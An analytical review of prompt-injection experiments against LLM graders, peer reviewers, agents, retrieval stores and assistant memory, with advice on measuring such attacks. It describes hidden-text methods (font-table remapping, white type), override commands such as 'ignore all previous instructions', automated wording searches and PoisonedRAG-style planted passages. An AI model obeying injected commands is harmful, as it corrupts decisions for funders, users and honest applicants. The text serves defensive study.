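When Yorke told the judge to give a verdict without reasoning, 41.6% of outcomes differed from the standard set-up. The rerun rates were 21.2% and 5.6%, which average 13.4%, so the excess was 28.2 points. Part of an excess can come from verdicts becoming more consistent rather than more favourable, so the direction of the flips also matters. Between two unchanged runs, 56 of her outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. A researcher who counted only the moves in an attacker's favour would have found an 11% success rate with no attack.

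Testing only low-scoring documents produces a similar illusion. Some of them scored low by bad luck and will tend to do better next time. If $\mu$ is now the average score of all documents and $\rho$ is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between them, a document that scored $s$ in its control run will score on average about

$$\mu + \rho\,(s - \mu)$$

on an unaltered rerun. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which had two models score the same answers 50 times, puts $\rho$ at 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini. With an average of 6, an application that scored 4 would then be expected to score 4.84 on a rerun, a gain of 0.84 without any injected text.

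Li, Xiong and colleagues measured the effect of injection only on papers with control scores below 8, where they expected it to be most visible. They set the temperature to zero, which reduces the variation between runs but doesn't remove it, so some papers chosen for their low scores could score higher on a second run even without injection. Chance cannot explain results such as GPT-4o-mini's, where scores rose for over 90% of the low-scoring papers from two conferences, but it could explain much of the 9.5% that rose with GPT-5.4. Researchers can avoid the problem by using one control run to choose documents and comparing the injected scores with other control runs.

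High-scoring documents are no better, because the top of the scale limits how far their scores can rise. Wanjura and colleagues dealt with this by designing their rubric to keep control scores near the middle of the scale. That seems better than choosing the weakest documents, because it leaves room for scores to rise without favoring documents that scored low by chance.

Errors can also arise after the model has answered, when software turns its reply into a number. Wanjura and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to extract the scores, although it was the most easily manipulated grader in their study. The extractor received only the grader's reply, so the hidden command could affect it only if the reply repeated that command. Sahoo and colleagues count a malformed reply as no change in score. This rule makes sense when an attacker needs a valid acceptance, but it treats a model that breaks down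 the same as one that reviews the paper normally. Yorke had usable verdicts from all but 4 of 17,000 calls, so her rule for unusable replies hardly mattered. Such a rule could determine the result if injected text makes replies fail more often.

Many runs of a few documents can make an estimate look more precise than it is. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true effect between documents. The standard error of the score shift is

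$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{N} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{NR}}$$

and extra runs shrink only the second term. Suppose $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are both 1. Ten documents with ten runs of each version give a standard error of 0.35. A hundred documents with one run of each use the same 200 calls and give 0.17. Someone who treated the ten documents' hundred pairs of runs as independent would wrongly report 0.17 for them too.

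Documents that share an attack can also resemble one another. Wu and Lim combined 30 attacker goals with 17 tasks to make 510 cases, so they calculated their margin of error by resampling whole goals and tasks. This gave a range of 0% to 6.3% for the 1.8% success rate, whereas treating the cases as independent would have given roughly 0.9% to 3.3%.

Finally, a model that resists a fixed list of commands may still be manipulated by an attacker who revises the text after each attempt. Wu and Lim's program tried 24 further wordings for each case and kept those that raised the probability of the attacker's option. The success rate rose from 1.8% to 3.5%. The program could only recombine set phrases, so 3.5% is not an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve. Wang, Chi and Jiang's attack searched through freely written comments and succeeded against Jev far more often, though on different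 tasks.

A search also needs new runs to confirm its result, because the best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. If 25 wordings have no effect and $\sigma$ is 0.5, the highest of their scores will be about one point above the average. Wu and Lim therefore tested each chosen wording on five new calls.

### What a report should state

Yorke recommends reporting the change in the overall score and the share of individual outcomes that changed, with the same two figures for an unchanged rerun of every set-up. A study of injected text needs some further details if others are to compare its result with their own:

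- the model version, settings, rubric and decision rule, including any cut-off;
- the injected and neutral texts, their positions, and the text that reached the model after extraction;
- how the researchers chose the documents, how many there were, and how many runs each version had;
- the control scores and their run-to-run variation;
- the score shift and the flips in each direction, with margins of error that keep all runs of a document together;
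- the definition of success, and whether it applies to a run or to a document;
- the number of failed or unreadable replies for each version;
- whether the attacker could revise the text, how many attempts it had, and how the final text did on fresh runs.

Publishing the score from every run is better still, because a funder with a cut-off of 5.8 could then work out its own flip rate from a study that used a cut-off of 7.

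## What controlled experiments on reviewing, grading and choosing found

Two experiments from the spring of 2026 seem to contradict each other in their overall conclusions, but their results mostly agree when compared model by model. In April, Wanjura and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School reported that the leading models largely resisted hidden commands when grading papers. In May, Li and colleagues called prompt injection "highly effective" against models that review papers in their benchmark, *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*.

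### Grading essays and research papers

Wanjura and colleagues used 144 papers. Half were student papers in English, biology, psychology and political science, and half were much longer research papers drawn at random from the top 10,000 on the preprint site SSRN. The models scored each paper 0, 1 or 2 on each of clarity of purpose, structure, use of evidence, depth of analysis and quality of writing, for a total out of 10.

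Each paper had a control version and six altered versions, which contained a short or long command at the beginning, middle or end. The short command was one sentence telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and give full points. The long one was a paragraph that claimed absolute authority over all earlier instructions, demanded a perfect score on every criterion and told the model not to mention the message.

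Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 were leading models at the time, while GPT-4o mini was older and smaller. The team ran GPT-5.2 both with no reasoning before the answer and with a little, which made five set-ups in total. Each set-up graded every version ten times, giving $144 \times 7 \times 10 \times 5 = 50{,}400$ gradings. The team's summary gives roughly 40,000, probably because it leaves out GPT-4o mini, since the other four set-ups account for 40,320.

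Across the leading models, the commands raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point out of 10. Wanjura and colleagues call this negligible for most practical grading. But a funder runs one model, and the effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.5's scores barely changed in any condition, and GPT-5.2 showed only small effects. Gemini 3 Pro's scores rose by more than 10 percentage points when the long command was at the beginning or in the middle of a research paper, but did not rise when it was at the end. GPT-4o mini's scores rose by an average of nearly 20 percentage points, or almost two points out of 10.

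Gemini 3 Pro was more vulnerable on the research papers than on the student papers. The research papers' greater length is an obvious possible cause, since a model may follow its original instructions less reliably when the input is long. However, the two sets also differ in subject and style, and nobody shortened the research papers to see whether the difference disappeared.

The models that resisted almost never reported the command. Leading models mentioned it in 1.4% of gradings, and Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant, in only 0.1%. Nearly all the mentions concerned commands in the middle of a paper. The models mentioned short commands more often than long ones (2.3% against 0.6%), but only the long command included an instruction not to mention it, so the difference may have little to do with length. A funder can't take the absence of a warning as evidence that an application contains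 no such command.

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) inserted an order to award the maximum score into student essays. The grading prompt was deliberately simple and had no protection against such orders. Marks rose by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, with increases ranging from 2 to 16 points. The average rise was nearly a quarter of the scale, a slightly larger share than GPT-4o mini's in the Wharton study. The paper suggests marking where the essay begins and ends and telling the grader not to treat commands inside it as instructions.

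### Reviewing conference papers

Experiments in 2025 had already found large effects on peer review. According to Li and colleagues, *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* found that simple hidden commands could push acceptance to nearly 100% in susceptible models. Zhu and colleagues found a much smaller effect, an average rise of 0.35 points.

The 2026 benchmark covers more models. Li and colleagues had 12 models review 898 papers from the AI conferences NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025, each with and without a hidden instruction. They hid the instruction by altering a font's table, which links each stored character to the shape shown on the page. A person sees something like a copyright notice, but software that extracts the characters gets an order to ignore all previous instructions and give only a positive review. Because the text is visible,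 a check for white or tiny type would miss it.

The table shows the share of papers whose score rose with the instruction, counting only those the same model had scored below 8 out of 10 without it.

| Model | Version dated | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 96% | 92% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2024 | 100% | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | April 2025 | 55% | 59% | 12% |
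| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 77% | 76% | 75% |
| Qwen3 235B | July 2025 | 45% | 46% | 29% |
| GPT-5 mini | Aug 2025 | 20% | 10% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 10% | 13% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Dec 2025 | 74% | 73% | 74% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | March 2026 | 78% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 22% | 8% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 79% | 74% | 76% |

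The three Gemini models also raised the scores of 63% to 71% of these papers to at least 8, which Li and colleagues treat as the acceptance threshold. GPT-5.4 did so for fewer than 5% at every conference. Because the team selected papers based on one low score, chance may explain some of the small rises among the GPT-5 models and Claude Haiku 4.5, but not rises in three-quarters of the papers.

GPT-4o mini is the only model tested in both this study and the Wharton one, and it was highly vulnerable in both. Related models also behaved similarly across the two studies. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 resisted in one, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly resisted in the other. Gemini models were the most vulnerable of the recent commercial systems in both. One team tested mainly resistant models while the other included many vulnerable ones, which explains much of the difference between their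 headline findings.

The figures for individual models need care because the models differed in which papers they scored as weak. Llama 3.3 70B scored fewer than 7% of the NeurIPS papers below 8, although the conference had rejected half of the sample. Its 100% is therefore based on about 20 papers, and its 38% for ICLR 2025 is three papers out of eight. An author whose paper went to this model would have had little reason to cheat. By contrast, GPT-5.4 mini scored nearly every paper below 8.

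The models differed in the same way when compared with human reviewers. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored papers 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than people had, while GPT-5.4 scored the two ICLR sets about half a point lower. Even when a model's average was close to the human average, its scores for individual papers could be two points too low or four points too high. Hidden commands are therefore only one source of wrong scores, and perhaps not the main one for a lenient model.

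Li and colleagues also counted the criticisms in each review and concluded that the hidden instruction softened the text even where the score stayed the same. The evidence for this is weak. Claude Haiku 4.5 listed fewer criticisms for about 39% of the papers after the injection, but the count would also vary between two runs without an injection, and the team doesn't report how often it rose. For the ICLR 2023 papers, GPT-4o mini's scores rose in 92% of cases and its criticisms fell in only 21%, while GPT-5.4's scores rose in 8% and its criticisms fell in 33%. If the count measured manipulation well, we would expect GPT-4o mini's criticisms to fall more often than GPT-5.4's.

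It is also unclear why some models' scores were so much harder to inflate on ICLR 2025 papers. GPT-4o mini went from 92% on ICLR 2023 to 26% on ICLR 2025 with the same instruction and rating scale, while the Gemini models hardly changed. Using only one of these conferences would have given a very different picture of GPT-4o mini.

Reviewers who use AI informally are more likely to upload a paper to a chatbot than to call a model through a programming interface. In a preprint, *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026) ran 5,600 experiments on two widely used chatbots, testing several ways of injecting text into NeurIPS and ICLR manuscripts. The manuscripts all dated from before November 2022, when capable language models were not yet widely available, so AI-written prose was unlikely to affect the results. However, the chatbots may have been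 trained on these papers and their published reviews. Instructions near the start of a manuscript consistently had more influence than later ones.

### Complete reviewing systems

A conference or funder may use a system that calls a model several times and combines the results. *Beyond Imitation*, published by a team at Sakana AI in October 2026, tested four such systems. The team took 50 rejected papers, most originally submitted to ICLR 2025, and added text in tiny white type after each conclusion. One of the systems, LLM-Review, cuts off long papers and might have cut the added text, so the team put it directly into that system's input.

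Three of the four systems give a score themselves. For all four, the team also had GPT-4.1 estimate a score from the text of the review, with any score removed.

| System | Main model | System's own score, before and after | Score estimated from the prose, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Layered Review | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.44 → 6.70 | 7.30 → 8.00 |
| LLM-Review | GPT-4.1 | none | 6.88 → 9.30 |
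| AI Reviewer | o4-mini | 6.68 → 8.00 | 7.16 → 7.88 |
| AgentReview | GPT-4o | 5.68 → 6.11 | 5.51 → 7.19 |

After reading the reviews, the team concluded that the injected text strongly influenced all four systems. But in the first row, the score from the team's own system, Multi-Layered Review, rose by only 0.26 points. Wanjura and colleagues call a rise of the same size, 2.6 percentage points on a 10-point scale, negligible.

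The averages match but probably hide different patterns. In the Sakana AI experiment, the standard deviation of the change was 1.85 points, so many individual scores moved much further than the average. Multi-Layered Review noticed the hidden text in 8 of the 50 papers and treated most of these cases as serious ethical violations. Suppose that those eight papers lost 4 points each and the other 42 gained about 1.07 each. The average change would be

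$$\frac{8 \times (-4) + 42 \times 1.07}{50} \approx 0.26$$

and the standard deviation would be about 1.86. These changes are invented, but they fit the published figures closely. If the real ones were similar, an author whose trick went unnoticed gained a full point, and the average looked harmless only because the system punished the authors it caught.

The scoring instructions made such punishment possible. Multi-Layered Review's scale lists unaddressed ethical considerations as grounds for the lowest score, so a model that detected an injection had a rule for penalizing it. All five criteria in the Wharton rubric concern the quality of the paper, so a grader that detected a command had no criterion for deducting marks. This may be one reason the models ignored commands without mentioning them.

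The other rows show that a system's score and its prose can move by different amounts. AgentReview's own score rose by only 0.43, but the score estimated from its text rose by 1.68. The team attributes the smaller rise to AgentReview scoring nearly everything between 4 and 6. AgentReview's scores are also a poor measure of quality. In a separate test on unaltered papers, the scores estimated from its reviews correlated with human scores at only 0.01 to 0.20 at three conferences, compared with 0.43 to 0.59 for Multi-Layered Review. Manipulating AgentReview's score would therefore gain an applicant little, though favourable prose could still sway a human editor.

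Combining reviews did not stop hidden text from raising scores in AI Reviewer. The system produces five reviews and then has the model merge them, without giving the merging step the injected text. Its own score still rose by 1.32 points, presumably because the hidden text had already inflated the five reviews. The score estimated from the prose rose by about half as much. The team suggests that the merging step helped limit this second rise, along with a section on limitations that the injected text did not target.

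Several differences could explain why these systems did worse than most of the models in the Wharton study, most likely the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and GPT-4o all came out before the leading models that Wanjura and colleagues used, and scores from the small version of GPT-4.1 were fairly easy to inflate in the benchmark by Li and colleagues. The task also differed, because an open-ended review constrains the model less than five marks of 0, 1 or 2. The injected texts differed too, and the Sakana AI team put its text only after the conclusion.

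Nobody has separated these causes. When the Sakana AI team measured how well the systems find errors in papers, it switched LLM-Review to a Claude model and found that both the model and the system's design mattered. It did not make that switch for the injection test. Running Claude Opus 4.5 inside AI Reviewer, first with the Wharton commands and then with the Sakana AI text, would reveal more than another comparison of complete systems.

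### A model that returns a choice

A written review can change in tone without changing the score, and the change in tone is hard to measure. Jev avoids this problem by returning a choice with a probability for each option. In September 2026, Wu and Lim used it to measure influence too weak to change a decision.

Their 510 cases came from InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents. In each case, Jev received the user's request, a record of the steps taken so far and a software tool's latest result, which contained the attacker's command. It then chose whether to complete the task, call the same tool again or call the tool the attacker wanted. Because Jev was choosing its next step, the rates don't carry over to grading, but the set-up resembles grading a document that contains a command.

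The average rise of 0.043 in the probability of the attacker's option understates the attack's effect. In repeated runs, the probability of the right option fell by 0.084, about twice as much. The rest of that probability went to the third option, which served neither the user nor the attacker. In single runs, the attack changed about 17 of the 510 decisions, but only nine to the attacker's option. Counting only the attacker's successes would miss the other eight, in which the user also got a wrong decision.

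Small shifts in probability can also help an attacker find better wordings. In Wu and Lim's automated search, the highest probability found for the attacker's option rose from an average of 0.043 to 0.084. It improved by at least 0.01 in 60% of cases, mostly within the first eight attempts. But in 488 of the 510 cases, Jev never chose the attacker's option in five fresh runs of the final wording. In most of these cases, an attacker who saw only Jev's choices would have had no sign of progress, while the probabilities showed which wordings came closer. A funder that returns detailed scores would give similar help to applicants who could resubmit.

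The attack's success depended heavily on how close the decision was before the search began. Wu and Lim measured the decision margin, which is the right option's lead over the attacker's option, with the original command present. They also separated cases where the attacker's text was inside a longer result from cases where it made up most of the result. The table shows how many decisions went to the attacker's option after the search.

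| Margin before the search | Attacker's text inside a longer result | Attacker's text most of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 12 of 12 | 1 of 1 |
| More than 0.1 | 1 of 468 | 4 of 29 |

The top row is less striking than it looks, because the original command had already changed at least eight of those 13 decisions. Of the 18 successes, 14 involved the same attacker goal, a request to dispatch emergency services. The bottom row is more informative. Where the margin was wide, the attack worked in 14% of cases if the attacker had written most of the tool's result and in 0.2% if not. Wu and Lim looked for this pattern only after seeing the results and describe it as exploratory. The pattern is still worrying for graders, because an applicant writes nearly everything in an application.

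The InjecAgent commands are unrelated to the user's task, so Jev's resistance to them doesn't mean it resists manipulation in general. The argumentative comments that Wang, Chi and Jiang tested changed its decisions far more often, although the tasks also differed.

### Wording, position and the age of the model

Some details of an injection had similar effects in different experiments. The clearest example is the phrase "ignore all previous instructions", which made attacks less effective in two experiments. Li and colleagues tested five wordings on Gemini 3 Flash, using low-scoring papers from ICLR 2023. An order to give only a positive review raised the scores of 85% of the papers, but putting the phrase before the same order reduced this to 73%. Wu and Lim found that, with Jev, the plain command led to the attacker's choice in 51 of 2,550 runs, and adding the phrase reduced this to none.

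One explanation is that the phrase now appears so often in examples of prompt injection that models have learned not to follow it. Neither team tested this, and the difference for Gemini is only about nine papers. Still, the finding suggests that a test using only the best-known phrase could make a model look safer than it is.

Hidden instructions raised scores more when they demanded a specific score than when they only called for favorable treatment. When the hidden text told Gemini 3 Flash to write a positive review and assign 10 out of 10, every paper's score rose to at least 8. Telling it not to mention negatives raised only 37% of scores. In the Wharton study, the long command, which demanded a perfect mark on each criterion, likewise had more than twice the effect of the short one on the leading models and up to six times the effect on GPT-4o mini. The long command was also more insistent,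 so its length or tone, rather than the precise demand, may be the reason. Repeating the instruction didn't help. On Gemini 3 Flash, a single instruction raised 58% of scores, while three to nine copies raised between 47% and 52%.

Studies conflict on where in a document an inserted instruction works best. Torrielli and colleagues found that early text was most effective on the chatbots they tested. The Wharton study found the same for Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4o mini was most vulnerable to instructions at the end. Li and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash was also more vulnerable at the end, with 91% of scores rising when the instruction came last and 73% when it came first. Even two Gemini 3 models showed opposite patterns, so a funder can't protect itself by checking only the first or last page.

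A model's age does not reliably predict how well it resists manipulation. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, GPT-5 mini resisted much better than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is nine months newer. Size may matter, and Wanjura and colleagues advise caution with smaller models, but GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, both small commercial models, mostly resisted. The developer's training seems to matter more than age or size, but developers publish too little about it to show which part makes the difference.

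The models that resisted may still be vulnerable to other commands, since Wanjura and colleagues tested only two fixed ones and note that more sophisticated commands could have a greater effect. Apart from Jev, the newest model in any of the experiments dates from May 2026, so a funder using a later model would have to run the comparison itself.

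## Retrieval stores, assistant memory and scraped pages: cases between the two

In most of the experiments so far, the injected text affected only the case that contained it. An applicant could instead plant text in a document collection that the funder's system searches, in an assistant's saved notes, or on a web page that search engines and training crawlers may both collect. Such text can influence many later decisions, as poisoned training data does, but often without changing the model's weights.

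### Retrieval stores

Suppose the funder's system checks the claims in each application against a retrieval store of papers, reports and web pages. A program called a retriever uses the functions $f_Q$ and $f_T$ to turn the question $Q$ and every stored text $T$ into vectors, then computes how similar they are, $\mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))$. It puts the $k$ most similar texts into the model's context. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

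A planted text has to meet two conditions. It must rank among the top $k$ texts (the retrieval condition), and it must then lead the model to the attacker's answer (the generation condition). If the model would almost never give that answer otherwise, then

$$\Pr(\text{success}) \approx \Pr(\text{retrieved}) \times \Pr(\text{attacker's answer} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, built an attack that handles the conditions one at a time. In their example, the question is who runs OpenAI and the false answer is Tim Cook. GPT-4 writes a passage of about 30 words reporting that Cook has left Apple for the job. The attacker checks that a model gives the false answer after reading only this passage, and has GPT-4 try again if it doesn't. The attacker then pastes the question in front of the passage so that it resembles the question closely enough to be retrieved.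 The attack requires no access to the store's existing contents, the retriever or the model that answers.

In the main test, the store held about 2.7 million texts from Wikipedia. Zou and colleagues planted five more for each of 100 questions, and the retriever returned five texts per question. The table gives the results for Google's PaLM 2 when they planted the full text or something simpler.

| Planted text | Planted share of the retrieved texts | Attack success rate |
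|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% |
| False passage only | 48% | 69% |
| Command to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| Question followed by false passage | 96% | 97% |

Text containing only the question was always retrieved but gave the model no reason to answer wrongly. The false passage was persuasive, but without the question it was often not retrieved. On another dataset, the false passage succeeded every time without the question, so the retrieval condition can be easy to meet.

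Zou and colleagues' test favoured the attacker, because they planted five texts per question and the model read only five. On average, 4.8 of those five were false, which left almost nothing to contradict them. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allowed only one planted text per question and still reported effective manipulation. Zou and colleagues also used models that are now old and questions with short factual answers, and a score for originality might be harder to manipulate.

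More recent work measures the two conditions separately. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested the generation condition by giving models a country's state media to read before asking them about territorial disputes. The models' answers shifted towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English.

In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) examined what live assistants retrieve by collecting 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The answers were still generally factual, so many of these sources were retrieved without making the answer false.

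Demos, a British think tank, looked at both conditions together by asking models from five developers about 50 narratives from one Russian outlet under EU sanctions. According to Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, a Latvian news report, 16.6% of answers used the outlet's material in a way that could spread its claims, while 52% rejected or refuted them. OpenAI objected that the model tested was no longer in use and had never been part of ChatGPT. Neither audit involved planting text, so their percentages are not attack success rates.

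The funder's weak point may be how its system chooses search terms. The attack Zou and colleagues describe requires the attacker to know the question in advance. If the funder's software builds its searches from the application's wording, the applicant can control the query and post a matching passage on a website or preprint server.

An attack on a store adds a document and its vector. It affects everyone whose question retrieves the document, for as long as the document stays in the store and ranks highly. The funder can end the effect by deleting the document and any copies, without retraining anything. If the system searches the open web, the funder can only exclude pages, and blocklists do this poorly. *SWARM* (2026), a dataset of 2,183 search results in nine languages, found that a blocklist missed most documents supporting Russian propaganda narratives, because mainstream sites also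 carried such content.

All these cases are decision manipulation, because the text works through the context, although the usual names suggest data poisoning. Demos calls the planting of false material on credible-looking sites "RAG poisoning", according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Zou and colleagues use "poisoned" in their title but state that they do not poison any training data. Vassilev and colleagues, in their taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classify the attack as indirect prompt injection. That name is closer, although the most successful text in the table is data injection rather than a command.

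### Assistant memory

Many AI assistants save notes about a user and draw on them in later conversations. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (February 2026) describes companies that try to add their own notes to this memory. Their websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that links to the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt includes a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Some companies sent similar links by email.

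This text reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it. A defence that ranks the user's instructions above outside content would therefore have little basis for rejecting it, though it might catch the same sentence hidden in a web page.

Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic for 60 days and found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. All the companies were real businesses, including a security vendor. Free software supplies the code for the buttons, so a company needs little skill to add one.

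These figures count attempts. A link changes a recommendation only if a user clicks it, the assistant saves the note, and the note affects a later answer. Microsoft illustrates the saving step with a fictional website that an assistant adds to its list of trusted sources. It does not report how many real users clicked, how many notes assistants saved or how many recommendations changed, and it includes no control runs comparing an assistant's recommendations with and without such a note. Its story of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier because of a planted note is hypothetical. Microsoft also reports that success varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot, no longer occurred.

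The counts don't give a rate either, because Microsoft doesn't state how many links it reviewed. People also come across these links outside email, so the true number of companies could be much higher.

A planted note normally affects only the user whose memory it is saved in, but it can affect any later conversation where the assistant draws on it. If a grants officer at the funder clicks a university's button, her assistant might favour that university each time she asks it to compare applications. Starting a new conversation would not help, because the note would still be in memory. Most assistants let users view and delete saved notes, but she would first have to suspect that something was there.

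This is also decision manipulation, because the weights don't change. Microsoft follows MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks, in classing the prompt that runs when the user clicks as prompt injection and the note that remains in memory as memory poisoning.

### The Pravda network

A page on the open web can influence a model through retrieval or training. The best-known dispute about such pages concerns the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin sources. The network published some 3.6 million articles in 2024, though one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded that the network was probably publishing for AI systems, and called the tactic *LLM grooming*.

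*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) is an audit published in March 2025 for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. They put each claim into three prompts: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation. Across all 450 answers, the chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55%, refuted it in 48.22% and gave no useful response in 18.22% (full report, copy in the AI Incident Database, 2025).

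The chatbots repeated a false claim in 151 answers, but only 56 answers linked to a Pravda article containing one, and some answers that cited Pravda refuted the claim. At least 95 answers therefore repeated a claim without linking to the network. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, which could explain many of these. But the network copies its material from elsewhere, so a chatbot could have found the claim on another site.

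The audit describes the network as infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data" and also discusses saturation of their training data. Later accounts often kept only the training-data claim, which appears in the headlines of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) and the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Sadeghi, who has since moved to the company Alethea, now defines LLM grooming by what AI systems "retrieve and synthesize".

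In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues challenged NewsGuard's audit. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using prompts meant to evade safety filters, and for mixing claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as disinformation. They then asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 yes-or-no questions, four times from each of two countries, and got 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited Pravda, usually while disputing the claim.

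The 33% and 5% figures come from different methods, so the gap between them doesn't show that the problem shrank. NewsGuard included leading and hostile prompts, tested more chatbots, and counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim, even with a warning. Separate results for its neutral questions would have allowed a fairer comparison, but NewsGuard didn't publish them.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to *data voids*, topics on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 citations came from NewsGuard's questions or from questions about obscure details in Pravda's own stories, and none came from the three questions about widely debunked claims. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of question.

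Poisoned training data should also work best on obscure subjects, which weakens this argument. The two explanations can also both be true. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill some voids whether or not it aims at them, and Alyukov and colleagues concede that they can't entirely rule out deliberate targeting. Most importantly, citations mostly show what a chatbot found by searching. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim and never cited Pravda. Those answers could have come from the model's weights, from other websites or from invention, and the test can't distinguish between these sources.

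Later tests suggest that Pravda is a small part of a larger problem. In the Latvian study, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that the network supplied only 1% of citations to hostile-state sources, and that openly Russian state media and institutions dominated. These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids can't be the main explanation there. Citations didn't increase before the election, which the team interprets as a sign that the way assistants ordinarily search mattered more than a coordinated campaign. The German broadcaster NDR found Pravda named as a source in 2 of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

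The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* gives a much more alarming estimate of at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month in the EU. It extrapolates from surveys, search trends and similar figures rather than counting answers that people received.

### Evidence that training caused a repeated claim

Some of NewsGuard's examples almost certainly came from search. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its audit on 6 March. Developers normally stop collecting training data months before they release a model, so the model is very unlikely to have been trained on that article. For older claims, an investigator needs tests that can distinguish whether the claim came from search or from training data.

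| Test | Expected if search is the cause | Expected if training is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again with search and memory off | The claim disappears | The claim remains |
| Ask about a claim first published after the training data ended | The model can repeat it | The model cannot have learned it |
| With search off, give the first half of a distinctive sentence | The model cannot complete it | The model may complete it |
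| With search off, compare models trained with and without the pages | No difference | Only the first repeats the claim |

The first test is the easiest but is not sufficient, because a model with search off may repeat a claim that it learned from another site or that the question assumed was true. The last test is the strongest because it directly measures the training effect in the four-way comparison.

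*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides this kind of evidence for Chinese state media. The researchers matched 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset, to articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They then gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from such articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the dataset.

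Finally, they continued pre-training Llama 2 13B, an open model, on one of three sets of Chinese text. The sets were news scripted by the government, unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and a random sample of other web text. All three made the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to the Chinese government, and the scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. The original was trained on little Chinese text, and the new text came at the end of training, so the same articles might have less effect when a developer mixes them into a full training run.

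Waight and colleagues do not consider any single result decisive, and they think the influence so far is probably unintentional. They describe the mechanism as similar to data poisoning. That comparison fits, except that poisoning normally implies an attacker who wants to change the model.

Nobody appears to have published comparable evidence for Pravda, but it could be gathered. The network's German site contains translation errors, according to Centrum.cz, and a model that reproduced those errors with search off would probably have trained on the articles or on copies of them. An open developer could also compare a small model trained with the network's pages to one trained without them. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) already supplies half of that comparison, since it describes removing Pravda domains and other EU-sanctioned sites from a model's training data.

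Removing domains from the training data doesn't remove every copy, since only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched came from known government or news sites. It also doesn't affect search, so an assistant built on a filtered model could still retrieve a Pravda article. Stopping both routes requires excluding the page from search results and from the next training set. If a model has already learned the claim, its developer also has to correct or retrain the model, and until then it may repeat the claim to any user who asks about the subject.

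### Drawing the line at the weights or at persistence

Whether these cases count as data poisoning or decision manipulation depends on how the two are distinguished. One criterion is whether the text changed the model's weights, and another is whether it can keep affecting later analyses.

| Case | Line at the weights | Line at persistence |
|---|---|---|
| False passage in a retrieval store | Decision manipulation | Poisoning |
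| Planted note in an assistant's memory | Decision manipulation | Poisoning |
| Web page that an assistant retrieves | Decision manipulation | Poisoning |
| Web page that a developer trains on | Data poisoning | Poisoning |

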